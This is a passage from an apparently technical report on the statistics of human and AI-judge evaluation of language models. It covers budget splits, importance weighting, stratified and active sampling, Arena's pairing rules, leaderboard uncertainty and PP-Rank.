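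The next table shows several ways to get the precision of 385 human comparisons, or ±5 points, when the saving ratio is 13%. Human verdicts cost 85 cents each, as before. A judged pair, including both answers, costs one cent, the low end of the estimate in *Human or Synthetic?*.

| Pairs the judge labels | Human comparisons | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 385 | $327 |
| 500 | 372 | $321 |
| 1,000 | 353 | $310 |
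| 2,000 | 344 | $312 |
| 5,000 | 338 | $338 |

The evaluator needs at least 335 human comparisons, however many pairs the judge labels. After the first thousand or so, additional judge labels cost more than the human comparisons they replace, and with 5,000 the evaluator would have spent less without a judge.

### The best split and the break-even price

Let c be the price of a human verdict and d the price of a judged pair, including its answers. The total cost is kc + nd. Multiplying it by the expression in square brackets gives the cost for a given precision, and only two of the resulting terms depend on how the evaluator divides the money: (1 − ρ²)d × n/k and ρ²c × k/n. One grows with n/k and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

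n/k = √( ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × c/d )

With a saving ratio of 13% and the prices above, it is best to use about 3.6 judged pairs per human comparison, or roughly 1,240 judged pairs and 349 human comparisons, at a cost of $309. Using the judge reduces the number of human comparisons by 9% and the total cost by less than 6%.

At the best split, the cost is

(√((1 − ρ²)c) + √(ρ²d))²

times a constant that depends on the required precision. Without a judge, it is c times the same constant. The judge is therefore worth using only if

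d/c < ((1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ)²

For a saving ratio of 13%, the right-hand side is 0.035, so a judged pair must cost less than 3.5% as much as a human verdict. When the saving ratio is small, the break-even price of a judged pair is about a quarter of that ratio times the price of a human verdict.

| Saving ratio | Break-even price, share of a human verdict | Break-even price at 85 cents per verdict | Cost saved if a judged pair costs 1 cent |
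|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (GPT-5.2 on GPT-4-1106-Preview) | 0.8% | 0.7 cents | none |
| 13% (68% agreement, evenly matched) | 3.5% | 3.0 cents | 6% |
| 24.8% (fine-tuned Skywork-8B on Arena) | 7.1% | 6.0 cents | 15% |
| 36% (perfect judge, people split 80 to 20) | 11.1% | 9.4 cents | 25% |

These figures are slightly biased against the judge because they leave out the cost of answers for the human-only plan, which also needs them. If a pair of answers costs as much as a judge label, the break-even price at a 13% saving ratio rises from 3.5% to about 4.8%.

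The result is sensitive to small changes in price. At two cents per judged pair, a 13% saving ratio reduces the total cost by only about 2%. If the answers already exist, as they do for a company with stored conversations, the evaluator pays only for the judge. Han and Kim paid about 0.6 cents per label, which covered one verdict in each order of the two answers. At that price, the total cost would fall by 7%.

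The evaluator can spend more on each judged pair when human verdicts are expensive, up to $1.74 if a specialist charges $50 per comparison. But answers to specialist tasks are often expensive to generate too. In the earlier example, the two AI agents cost $20 to run and the reviewer charges $5. Each additional judged task would cost four times as much as a verdict, so the evaluator shouldn't run new tasks there just for the judge.

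If judge labels were free, raising the saving from 12.2% to 24.8% by fine-tuning the judge would spare about 48 more human verdicts in an evaluation that needs 385, worth $41 in wages. Buying 33,000 votes to train the judge would cost about $28,000 at the same rate, so it would take almost 700 such evaluations to recover the money. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a company that already has the votes and regularly tests new models on the same kind of users.

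An evaluator can estimate the saving ratio from a first batch of human comparisons before paying for thousands of judge labels, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. These comparisons also count towards the win rate. However, a small batch gives only a rough estimate. If the correlation in 100 comparisons is 0.36, the 95% interval for the saving ratio runs from about 3% to 27%. At one cent per judged pair, the judge would cost more than it saves at the lower end of that interval and reduce the total cost by about a sixth at the upper end.

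## Does it help to choose which prompts people judge?

Choosing prompts can help an evaluator find the better of two models sooner, but it usually saves few comparisons when the goal is to estimate a win rate. It can also bias the estimate. Suppose that people compare two models on 100 prompts, and model A has 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is (30 + 25)/100, or 55%. If the evaluator skips the prompts that produce ties to save money, the estimate rises to 30/50, or 60%.

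The 60% is correct for prompts without ties. An evaluator who samples some prompts more heavily than others has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the win rate over all prompts.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting does this by counting a result for less if it had a high chance of being in the sample. Let f be a group's share of all prompts and g its share of the comparisons. Every score from that group gets the weight w = f/g, and the estimate from k comparisons is

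p̂ = (1/k) × Σ wz

Suppose the evaluator knows in advance which half of the prompts will end in ties, and spends only 20 of 100 comparisons on them.

| Group | Share of prompts | Comparisons | Total score | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A winner | 50% | 80 | 48 | 0.625 | 30 |
| A tie | 50% | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |

The plain average is 58%, and the weighted average is the correct 55%. Weighting works only if every prompt has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If an evaluator ranks the prompts and sends out only the top fifth, the rest have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for leaving them out.

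Weighting removes the bias, but it can add a lot of noise. A simple random sample of 100 comparisons from this population has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the evaluator draws each prompt independently with the probabilities in the table, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points, even though most of the comparisons go to prompts that produce a winner. The number of ties in the sample varies by chance, and each tie adds 1.25 points to the estimate. If tie prompts make up only 2% of the sample, their weight rises to 25, each tie adds 12.5 points, and the standard error is 17 points.

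A prediction of each score can remove most of this noise. Let m be the predicted score for a pair of answers and M the average prediction over all prompts. The evaluator weights only the difference between the human score and the prediction:

p̂ = M + (1/k) × Σ w(z − m)

With all weights equal to 1, this is prediction-powered inference. In the example, predicting 0.5 for every pair is enough. Ties then contribute nothing to the sum, and the standard error falls to 2.75 points when 20% of comparisons are on tie prompts and to 2.5 points when 2% are.

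But the design with weights of 25 is very fragile, because if the evaluator was wrong about those prompts and people split evenly between A and B on them, the standard error of the estimated win rate is 18 points. A simple safeguard is to draw half of the comparisons uniformly from all prompts and choose the prompts only for the other half. Every prompt then has at least half its normal chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 2.

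### The best way to spread the comparisons

Let u be the average squared difference between human scores and predictions in a group. If the predictions are right on average within each group, a group with kᵢ comparisons contributes

f²u / kᵢ

to the variance of the estimate. One more comparison lowers this by about f²u/kᵢ². If that reduction is larger in one group than in another, the evaluator should move comparisons to the group with the larger reduction. The best plan is the one where moving a comparison no longer helps, which happens when f√u/kᵢ is the same for every group. The number of comparisons should therefore be proportional to f√u, the group's size times the typical size of the error left after the prediction. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

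Compared with spreading the comparisons evenly, the share it saves is

1 − (average of √u)² / (average of u)

where both averages are over all prompts. The saving is large only if √u varies a lot from prompt to prompt, and for wins and losses it usually doesn't. If people prefer A's answer with probability q and the prediction is exactly q, then u = q(1 − q). A prompt that splits people 50 to 50 has √u = 0.5, one that splits them 80 to 20 has 0.4, and one that splits them 90 to 10 has 0.3. Even the last of these should get 60% as many comparisons as an evenly split prompt.

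If half the prompts split people 50 to 50 and the other half 90 to 10, the average of √u is 0.4 and the average of u is 0.17. The best plan then needs about 6% fewer comparisons (1 − 0.4²/0.17). In an evaluation that would otherwise need 385 comparisons, this saves 23, or $20 in wages at the *HAL* rate. The next table gives the saving for other populations of prompts.

| Prompts | Comparisons saved |
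|---|---|
| Half split 50–50, half 90–10 | 6% |
| q spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 7% |
| Half split 50–50, half 99–1 | 31% |
| 40% certain ties, the rest split 50–50 | 40% |
| 40% predicted ties, of which 80% are ties, the rest split 50–50 | 11% |

Choosing prompts helps most when the evaluator knows in advance which ones will tie. The evaluator can score those prompts 0.5 without asking anyone and without adding error, and spend the whole budget on the rest. This is realistic when both models give the same answer word for word, as they might to a short factual question, because software can find those pairs. But the saving depends on the ties being nearly certain. In the last row, one predicted tie in five turns out to have a winner, with wins and losses equally common, and the saving drops from 40% to 11%.

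All of these figures assume that the evaluator knows how large the error will be on each prompt and that every comparison costs the same. If costs differ, the best number of comparisons is proportional to f√u divided by the square root of the cost. If a verdict costs $1.75 for long answers and 85 cents for short ones, and the errors are the same size, a long pair should have about 70% of a short pair's chance of selection.

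### Deciding pair by pair

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, applied the same rule to pairs that arrive one at a time. A judge labels every pair, and the evaluator then decides at random whether to buy a human verdict, with a probability π that can differ from pair to pair. If j is the judge label, the pair contributes

- j, if there is no human verdict
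- j + (z − j)/π, if there is one

and the estimate is the average contribution. For example, suppose the judge label is 0.8, π is 0.25 and a person would choose B, for a score of 0. Three times in four, the contribution is 0.8. One time in four, it is 0.8 − 0.8/0.25 = −2.4. The average is 0, which is the human score, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is wrong.

The best π is proportional to √u, capped at 1 where the judge is very unreliable. The evaluator has to estimate u. If the judge label j is a calibrated probability, u is j(1 − j), which is largest when j is near 0.5. The overall size of π depends on the prices of human and judge labels, as in the earlier budget calculation.

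Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on the win rate of a GPT-4 preview model against Claude 2.1, using 1,073 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The judge was a small Gemma 3 model they had fine-tuned on comparisons between other models. Their method reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would have required.

This saving is much larger than people's votes usually allow, because the expensive labels were majority verdicts from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than human votes, and the judge had been trained to predict Gemini's choices. Most of the saving also came from having a judge at all. Giving every pair the same chance of getting an expensive label did almost as well as choosing pairs by their estimated error. Choosing pairs helped more when the researchers kept only the quarter of pairs on which the judge was most certain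 and the quarter on which it was least certain.

Two of their other datasets did have human labels. In one, people checked whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source document. Using the judge helped, but choosing which items people labeled added little. In the other, people rated summaries in several languages, and the judge was so weak that no method helped much.

The researchers also tested an ideal version that used the judge's actual error on each item, and it did considerably better than the practical version on most datasets. They conclude that better estimates of a judge's uncertainty would be valuable. For human win rates, though, this ideal is partly unattainable because people disagree with each other. Also, if there are no ties, an evaluator who knew that the judge had picked the wrong winner would already know the human verdict and wouldn't need to collect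 it.

### Active testing

Active testing uses similar methods to measure a single model's accuracy. The evaluator has a pool of unlabelled questions and a second model, called a surrogate, that predicts what the right answers are. The evaluator uses these predictions to find questions the model under test is likely to do badly on, and mostly collects labels for those.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation for active testing enough to make it practical for large models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after new labels came in. Berrada and colleagues put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated the surrogate. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the model under test. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could serve as the surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter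 version.

Their weights allow for the fact that nobody labels the same question twice. If the pool has N questions, the budget is M labels, and the m-th question had a chance c of being drawn at that step, its weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)c) − 1)

Under uniform sampling, c is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights are also 1 if the budget covers the whole pool, since there is nothing to correct. With 1,000 questions and 100 labels, if the first question drawn had half the chance of being picked that it would have under uniform sampling, it gets a weight of 1.9.

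On four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the median estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. But Berrada and colleagues measured the models with logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows without limit as a model gives less probability to the right answer. A few confident mistakes can make up much of the total, so it helps to look for them. A human score differs from any prediction between 0 and 1 by at most 1, so there is much less to gain from choosing the prompts.

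In one case, active testing did badly, and the researchers traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. When the surrogate predicts a small error on an easy question, that question is rarely sampled, but it gets a large weight if it is. A wrong label makes the measured error large, and the weight then multiplies it. Human comparisons would probably cause the same problem often, because a vote for the less popular answer has the same effect as a wrong label.

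Large weights also caused problems in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which applied active testing to models that write out their answers. The method failed to beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. Liu, Liu and colleagues first suspected the uncertainty measure, which treated two wordings of the same answer as different answers, but the method still failed after they switched to a measure based on meaning. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the tested model, so those questions had low chances of selection and very large weights.

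### Stratified sampling

Liu and colleagues solved this with stratified sampling, a simpler method. The evaluator divides the prompts into groups, called strata, fixes the number of comparisons in each, and draws prompts at random within each group. If z̄ is the average score in a group, the estimated win rate is

p̂ = Σ f z̄

where the sum runs over the groups. This estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any split of the budget, as long as every group gets at least one comparison. In effect, all prompts in a group share one weight, so a single odd prompt can't have an enormous one.

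Stratified sampling helps even if each group's share of the comparisons equals its share of the prompts. Suppose that half the prompts are about code, and that A wins 70% of comparisons on code and 40% on everything else. In a simple random sample, the share of code prompts varies by chance, which makes A look better or worse. Fixing that share gives the same precision with 9% fewer comparisons. This requires only a label for each prompt's type, not a judge or a guess about which prompts will be informative.

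An evaluator can also stratify the prompts by the judge's choice of winner. This saves a fraction ρ² of the comparisons, the same as correcting the average with PPI++, but the two savings overlap, so they can't be added together.

Giving some groups more than their proportional share of comparisons is riskier. In the earlier example, with half the prompts split 50 to 50 and half 90 to 10, the best plan gives the 50-50 group five comparisons for every three in the other group. This needs 6% fewer comparisons than dividing them equally. If the evaluator confuses the groups and reverses the ratio, the same precision takes 19% more comparisons than an equal division. An evaluator with weak evidence about the groups should therefore stay close to proportional shares.

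Liu and colleagues do this with a constant. A small surrogate model answers each question ten times, and they sort the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of those answers varies. One stratum holds the questions on which all ten answers agree. The number of labels for each stratum is proportional to

stratum size × (√(a(1 − a)) + 0.75)

where a is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another.

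The tests used three benchmarks of academic questions and one of questions about images, with each experiment repeated 3,000 times. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. Across all the tests, the method needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels to reach the same precision.

All four benchmarks have answer keys, and the goal was to estimate one model's accuracy. Questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a larger one too, which makes the strata useful. For a win rate, the strata would have to separate prompts where people prefer A from prompts where they prefer B. Judges predict these preferences only moderately well, so stratifying would probably help less.

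### Methods that only find the winner

Skipping ties is less of a problem if the evaluator only wants to know which model is better, because it changes the size of A's lead but not its direction. With 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties per 100 prompts, the evaluator needs about 385 comparisons to detect A's lead with 80% power. If the evaluator could avoid every tie, 188 would be enough.

Prompts on which most people agree are the best ones for finding the winner, but they can be the worst ones for estimating a win rate. To improve that estimate, the evaluator gives extra comparisons to prompts on which people split evenly, because those have the largest errors.

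*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find winners faster. The researchers took 100 prompts from each of several datasets and had pairs of small models answer them. They ranked the pairs of answers by how much the two models' word-by-word probabilities differed, expecting the most different pairs to rarely end in ties. Up to ten people compared each pair of answers, and a nearly even split also counted as a tie.

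When the two models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, the top fifth of the ranked prompts produced 55% fewer ties than a random selection. The reduction was 22% for two versions of another model, Dolly. In comparisons between Flan-T5 and Dolly, the same ranking produced 1.4% more ties than random selection.

Boubdir and colleagues also found that the ranked prompts identified the overall winner early, while a random order sometimes had the wrong model ahead after 30% of the votes. But the overall winner was determined from the same few hundred prompts, and the two Dolly models finished less than six rating points apart. That gap corresponds to a win rate of about 50.8%, which would take about 30,000 comparisons to detect, so matching the overall result is little evidence that the method finds the better model. The researchers warn that their ranking could introduce bias by favouring certain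 prompts, and recommend using it to decide which prompts to label first, not which to exclude.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, looked at the meaning of the answers instead. Their method, DiffUse, works as follows:

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents how the two answers differ.
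3. An algorithm groups prompts with similar differences into as many clusters as there are labels to buy.
4. The evaluator buys a label for the prompt nearest the centre of each cluster.

They tested it on 666 pairs of models and six tasks in summarization and question answering. In one experiment, they kept adding labels until the evidence for a winner reached a set level or they had used 200 labels. The table shows three of the six tasks.

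| Task | Labels used, DiffUse / random | Wrong winner, DiffUse / random | No decision, DiffUse / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 16 / 22 | 12% / 17% | 2% / 3% |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 29 / 119 | 4.2% / 0.7% | 6% / 56% |
| Questions without a source text (NaturalQuestions) | 189 / 192 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 93% / 96% |

DiffUse used 76% fewer labels than random sampling on NarrativeQA, but almost as many on NaturalQuestions, where the models were closer together. It also picked the wrong winner more often on NarrativeQA, partly because random sampling often reached no decision and so picked no winner.

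The method works by overstating the winner's lead. Often more than half of the prompts fall into one cluster where the two answers barely differ, and that cluster gets a single label. Most of the other labels go to prompts where the answers differ a lot, and the better model wins more often on those. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues confirm that the estimated lead is too large on average, especially with few labels.

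Stratified sampling would remove this bias by drawing one random prompt from each cluster and weighting its verdict by the cluster's size. But if one cluster held half the prompts, a single verdict would determine half the win rate. If people were evenly split on those prompts, that verdict alone would give the estimate a standard error of 25 percentage points.

Concentrating on prompts where the answers differ can even lead an evaluator to pick the wrong model. Suppose the answers differ greatly on a fifth of the prompts, and A wins 70% of the time on those but only 44% on the rest. A's overall win rate is then 49.2%, so people slightly prefer B, but an evaluator who used only the prompts with large differences would confidently choose A.

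DiffUse's results also relied on labels from automatic metrics rather than human votes. These metrics compare each answer with a reference text, and may favour one of two differently worded answers that a person would consider equally good. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) found that, on preference data, choosing dissimilar answers and active testing each usually took more comparisons than uniform sampling to identify a winner.

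Other ways of choosing prompts have modestly reduced the number of human judgments needed. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) studied machine translation and summarization in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* They selected texts on which automatic metrics gave the models very different scores, or on which the models' outputs varied most. They also tried item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. All three approaches beat random selection, and about 70% of the test data was enough to reach the same result as the full set.

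## Does it help to choose which models meet?

Choosing which models meet helps a lot when an evaluator only wants to find the best one. For scoring every model, it is little better than random pairing, and most of the gain comes from using results on some pairs to estimate the others. Large leaderboards need these estimates. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes on its main text leaderboard. Those models form 90,951 pairs, so spreading the votes evenly would give each pair about 100, only enough to measure its win rate to within ten points.

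### Comparing two models through a third

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B are the difference between their scores. An evaluator who has compared A with C and C with B can therefore add two differences:

ξ_A − ξ_B = (ξ_A − ξ_C) + (ξ_C − ξ_B)

If the models are evenly matched, n comparisons of one pair give a win rate with a variance of 0.25/n. Near 50%, log-odds change four times as fast as the win rate, so their variance is 4² × 0.25/n = 4/n. An indirect estimate compares two models through a third, so it combines the log-odds from two pairs. With n comparisons of each pair, the variances add up to 8/n. The indirect estimate therefore uses 2n comparisons to provide half the information of n direct ones, so each indirect comparison provides a quarter as much information as a direct one.

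But the same comparisons also help to place C, and the saving grows with the number of models. If K evenly matched models all meet each other n times, any two of them have n direct comparisons and K − 2 indirect routes, each as informative as n/2 direct comparisons, for a total equivalent to nK/2. With 50 models, every pair is measured as precisely as if it had 25 times as many direct comparisons. Measuring all 1,225 pairs separately to within five points would take about 472,000 comparisons, or $401,000 in wages at the *HAL* rate. With the Bradley–Terry model, about 18,900 comparisons are enough, or $16,000 in wages.

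Comparisons between closely matched models give the most information about the difference in their scores. If people prefer one model 90% of the time, a comparison gives only 36% as much information as one between equal models (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), because the result is easier to predict.

Some evaluators compare every model only with a fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval does. For evenly matched models and the same total number of comparisons, this design measures each model's gap to the baseline as precisely as a full round robin. It needs twice as many comparisons to match the round robin's precision on the gap between two other models. However, it measures win rates against the baseline directly, so they stay correct even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

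### When one score per model does not fit

Indirect comparison only works if a single score captures each model's strength. In this example, it doesn't:

| Pair | Share of people who prefer the first model |
|---|---|
| B against A | 55% |
| A against C | 80% |
| B against C | 60% |

Suppose model A beats model B 45% of the time and model C 80% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. B beats both of the others, but with equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks A first, because A's average win rate is 62.5% and B's is 57.5%. It also predicts that A beats B 53.5% of the time instead of 45%. An evaluator who needs the win rate for one particular pair should therefore compare those two models directly.

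The ranking also depends on how often each pair meets. If A and B meet more than twice as often as either of them meets C, the fitted model ranks B first. A leaderboard that mostly compares its top models with each other can therefore produce a different ranking from one that pairs models evenly, even with unlimited votes and the same voters.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *UniCBE*, measured how poorly a single score per model fits. They had GPT-4o judge 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, then compared each model's score against one opponent with its score against all of them. The average difference was about 5% of a typical model's score. They also found 81 preference cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in Arena's human votes, though some may be due to chance because the count included pairs with as few as 50 votes.

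### Chatbot Arena's pairing rule

Chiang and colleagues published a rule in 2024 for choosing the next pair of models on their site. A pair's chance of selection is proportional to

√(S/n) − √(S/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and S is the estimated variance of a single result. In the simplest version, S is p(1 − p). The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate and the second is the standard error after one more vote, so the rule favours pairs where another vote would narrow the interval most.

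The difference is roughly √S/(2n^1.5), which depends mainly on n. A pair with 100 votes is eight times as likely to come up next as an equally balanced pair with 400. Balance matters less. If two pairs have the same number of votes, one that splits people 90 to 10 has 60% of the chance of one that splits them evenly. Its chance rises as it falls behind in votes, and in the long run it gets about 82% as many as the evenly split pair, so the rule spreads votes fairly evenly.

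Chiang and colleagues tested the rule by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and drawing artificial votes from the fitted model. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, while the rule needed 4,400, or 35% fewer. For the models' scores, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and the rule needed 16,400, only 5% fewer. Each score combines information from many pairs, so having few votes for any one pair matters less.

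The artificial votes fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so this test couldn't reveal any bias from uneven pairing. Chiang and colleagues apply importance weighting to real votes to prevent this bias.

### How Arena pairs models now

Arena's policy of April 2026 describes a simpler practice. Public models typically have equal chances of selection, except that new and leading models have higher chances. New models need votes quickly, and showing strong models makes the site more pleasant to use. The policy doesn't specify how much higher these chances are. An older version, from when the company was called LMArena, gave a sampling weight of 3 to the ten highest-scoring models and a weight of 1 to the best model from each of the top ten providers.

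This practice has drawn criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that Arena showed closed models more often than open-weight ones, which gave the developers of closed models more data. Arena replied that it favours the best models regardless of who makes them.

Arena still reweights the votes, and according to its policy this keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. But reweighting can only correct for pairs that had some chance of meeting. Arena retires old models, so one retired in 2024 can't meet one released in 2026. The gap between their scores is estimated entirely from indirect comparisons, so its accuracy depends on the Bradley–Terry model being right.

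### How much uncertainty remains

The next table shows part of Arena's text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026, from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The last column converts each gap to the leader into a win rate.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
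| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |

The leader would beat the tenth model only 53.7% of the time, so the top ten are very closely matched. The width of each score's interval depends mainly on the model's own number of votes. For even matches against opponents whose scores are precisely known, the interval is about ±680/√votes rating points, or ±10 for 4,262 votes. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 2,906 votes and an interval of ±11. By late November, the model had 22,408 votes, almost eight times as many, and its interval was ±5.

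Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon has a margin of error of about 11 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. Detecting a lead that small with 80% probability takes about 19,600 direct comparisons. If the two models are compared only with other models, each needs about 39,000 comparisons, or four times as many in total.

Arena also reports a rank spread for each model, the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' intervals. In a snapshot from mid-November, the leader's spread was 1 to 3. A Google model in ninth place had 62,675 votes and an interval of only ±4, but its spread was 4 to 20 because so many models had similar scores.

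The uncertainty is greater on leaderboards for particular kinds of prompt, which have fewer votes. According to Arena, the top model's score on one of these had an interval of ±25 because it rested on 605 votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* describes an even less certain ranking on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29 and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

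### Looking only for the best model

An evaluator who wants to pick one model doesn't need to know whether another is 15th or 20th. Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, used this to save human comparisons with dueling bandits. These are algorithms that choose the next pair in the light of earlier results and soon stop spending comparisons on systems that keep losing. (Sorting algorithms with early stopping are another option.)

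They tested 13 such algorithms on 13 collections of human judgments from tasks such as translation and summarization. The goal was to find the system that beats each of the others more than half the time. They ran each algorithm 200 times and counted how many comparisons it took before its predicted winner was correct, and stayed correct, in at least 190 runs. The best algorithm, RMED, needed 80% fewer comparisons on average than comparing every pair of systems equally often. The table shows five of the 13 collections.

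| Task | Systems | Equal pairing | RMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 |
| Text written from data | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 |
| Summaries | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 |
| German to English (2016) | 10 | 3,032 | 864 |
| Finnish to English (2015) | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 |

The saving tends to be larger when there are more systems. In a test on subsets of the paraphrase systems, the number of comparisons needed grew with the square of the number of systems under equal pairing, but only linearly with RMED. Some of the other algorithms did worse than equal pairing on the Finnish translations.

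These counts are somewhat optimistic, because Mohankumar and Khapra already knew the right answer. An evaluator who doesn't know it needs further comparisons to tell when the algorithm's choice has become reliable.

Mohankumar and Khapra then added automatic metrics. A metric first eliminated clearly poor systems, and people judged only the pairs of texts on which it was uncertain. With a metric they had trained on human comparisons, this reduced the number of human comparisons by a further 89% on average. On text written from data, 40 human comparisons were enough. But the algorithm treats the metric's confident predictions as human votes, without correcting for bias, so a bad metric can distort the results. On one collection of grammar corrections, adding a weaker metric increased the number of human comparisons from 9,364 to 9,995. On the summaries, every metric did worse than guessing,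 and they left that collection out of this test. They recommend checking a metric against a few human judgments before using it.

### Sampling evenly

Yuan and colleagues advise the opposite, spreading comparisons as evenly as possible over models, opponents and prompts. A model's result varies with its opponent and prompt. These differences cancel out over the full set of combinations, but an uneven sample may contain too many combinations that favour one model. Random pairing is even only on average, so it also leaves some imbalance.

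Their method, UniCBE, gives each combination of two models and a prompt a priority and always picks the highest. The priority is the product of three parts:

- **Coverage.** The priority halves for each time the two models have already met, and for each time either of them has already appeared on that prompt.
- **Uncertainty.** Pairs with a less certain win rate get a higher priority.
- **Balance between models.** The priority also halves for each comparison that either model has already had, so a new model goes to the front of the queue.

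In the main test, GPT-4o judged 15 models at a time on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. UniCBE needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random pairing to estimate win rates with an average error of about one percentage point. Arena's 2024 rule did slightly better than random pairing, but not when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline did much worse than both random pairing and Arena's rule. Of the changes made to UniCBE, removing its coverage part reduced its performance the most.

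In a second test, Yuan and colleagues started with 11 models and added another after every 2,000 comparisons. UniCBE needed less than half as many comparisons as random pairing. After the first 2,000, each original model has had about 360 comparisons and the new model has had none. Random pairing includes the new model in only a sixth of the next comparisons, while UniCBE includes it in nearly all of them until it catches up. Arena already shows new models more often, which should give it some of this benefit.

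The 17% saving would probably be smaller with human votes. GPT-4o gave one fixed verdict on each of the 84,525 combinations, and the "true" win rate was the average of those verdicts, so the only source of error was the choice of combinations. With people, much of the error comes from disagreement between voters, which spreading comparisons evenly doesn't reduce. If disagreement makes up two thirds of the variance, as in Miller's example, a 17% saving on the rest is only about 6% overall. Yuan and colleagues also tested human votes on MT-Bench, where UniCBE again did best, but the results fluctuated because there were so few votes.

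The two pieces of advice serve different goals, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company choosing one of ten versions of its model can stop comparing the weak ones early, while a leaderboard has to score every model. The two methods can also produce different winners. In the earlier three-model example, B is the best model under Mohankumar and Khapra's definition because it beats both of the others, while a Bradley–Terry ranking with even pairing puts A first.

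### PP-Rank

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, from November 2026, proposes PP-Rank, which allows uneven pairing without the resulting bias. It estimates the Bradley–Terry scores that would fit best if every pair counted equally. In the three-model example, PP-Rank would eventually rank A first, however often people compared A and B.

PP-Rank combines importance weighting with a judge. Each human vote contributes

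[(z − m) − λ(j − m)] / π

where z is the human score, j is the judge label, m is the win probability that the fitted scores imply for the pair, and π is the chance that the platform would pick that pair at that moment. λ is the same multiplier as in PPI++. The judge also labels answers from every pair of models on a large set of other prompts, and the average of λ(j − m) over these prompts is added to the votes' average contribution. A contribution counts for one model in the pair and against the other, and PP-Rank finds the scores at which the total for every model is zero. The judge's bias cancels, as it does in PPI++.

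The weights can be very uneven. In the main simulation, the platform picked a pair from the current top five of ten models 90% of the time, and otherwise picked any pair at random. Each of the ten pairs among the current leaders had a 9.2% chance of selection, and each of the other 35 had a 0.22% chance. If the top five stayed the same, 10,000 votes would include about 920 on each leading pair and about 22 on each of the others. Each vote on a rare pair counts 41 times as much as a vote on a leading pair, which magnifies its noise. A good judge is especially useful for the rare pairs because it reduces the noise before the weight multiplies it.

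The best λ can differ from pair to pair, so the theory uses a separate λ for each pair, which can be close to zero where the judge predicts poorly. The main simulation used a single λ for all pairs, so it doesn't show how much separate values would help.

### Why every pair still needs human votes

The paper's proof that human votes must continue, however good the judge, is about how quickly errors shrink. If people's choices on a pair are noisy and the pair's chance of selection shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can have an error that falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the total number of votes. ("Well-behaved" excludes estimators that are unstable under tiny changes in people's preferences.)

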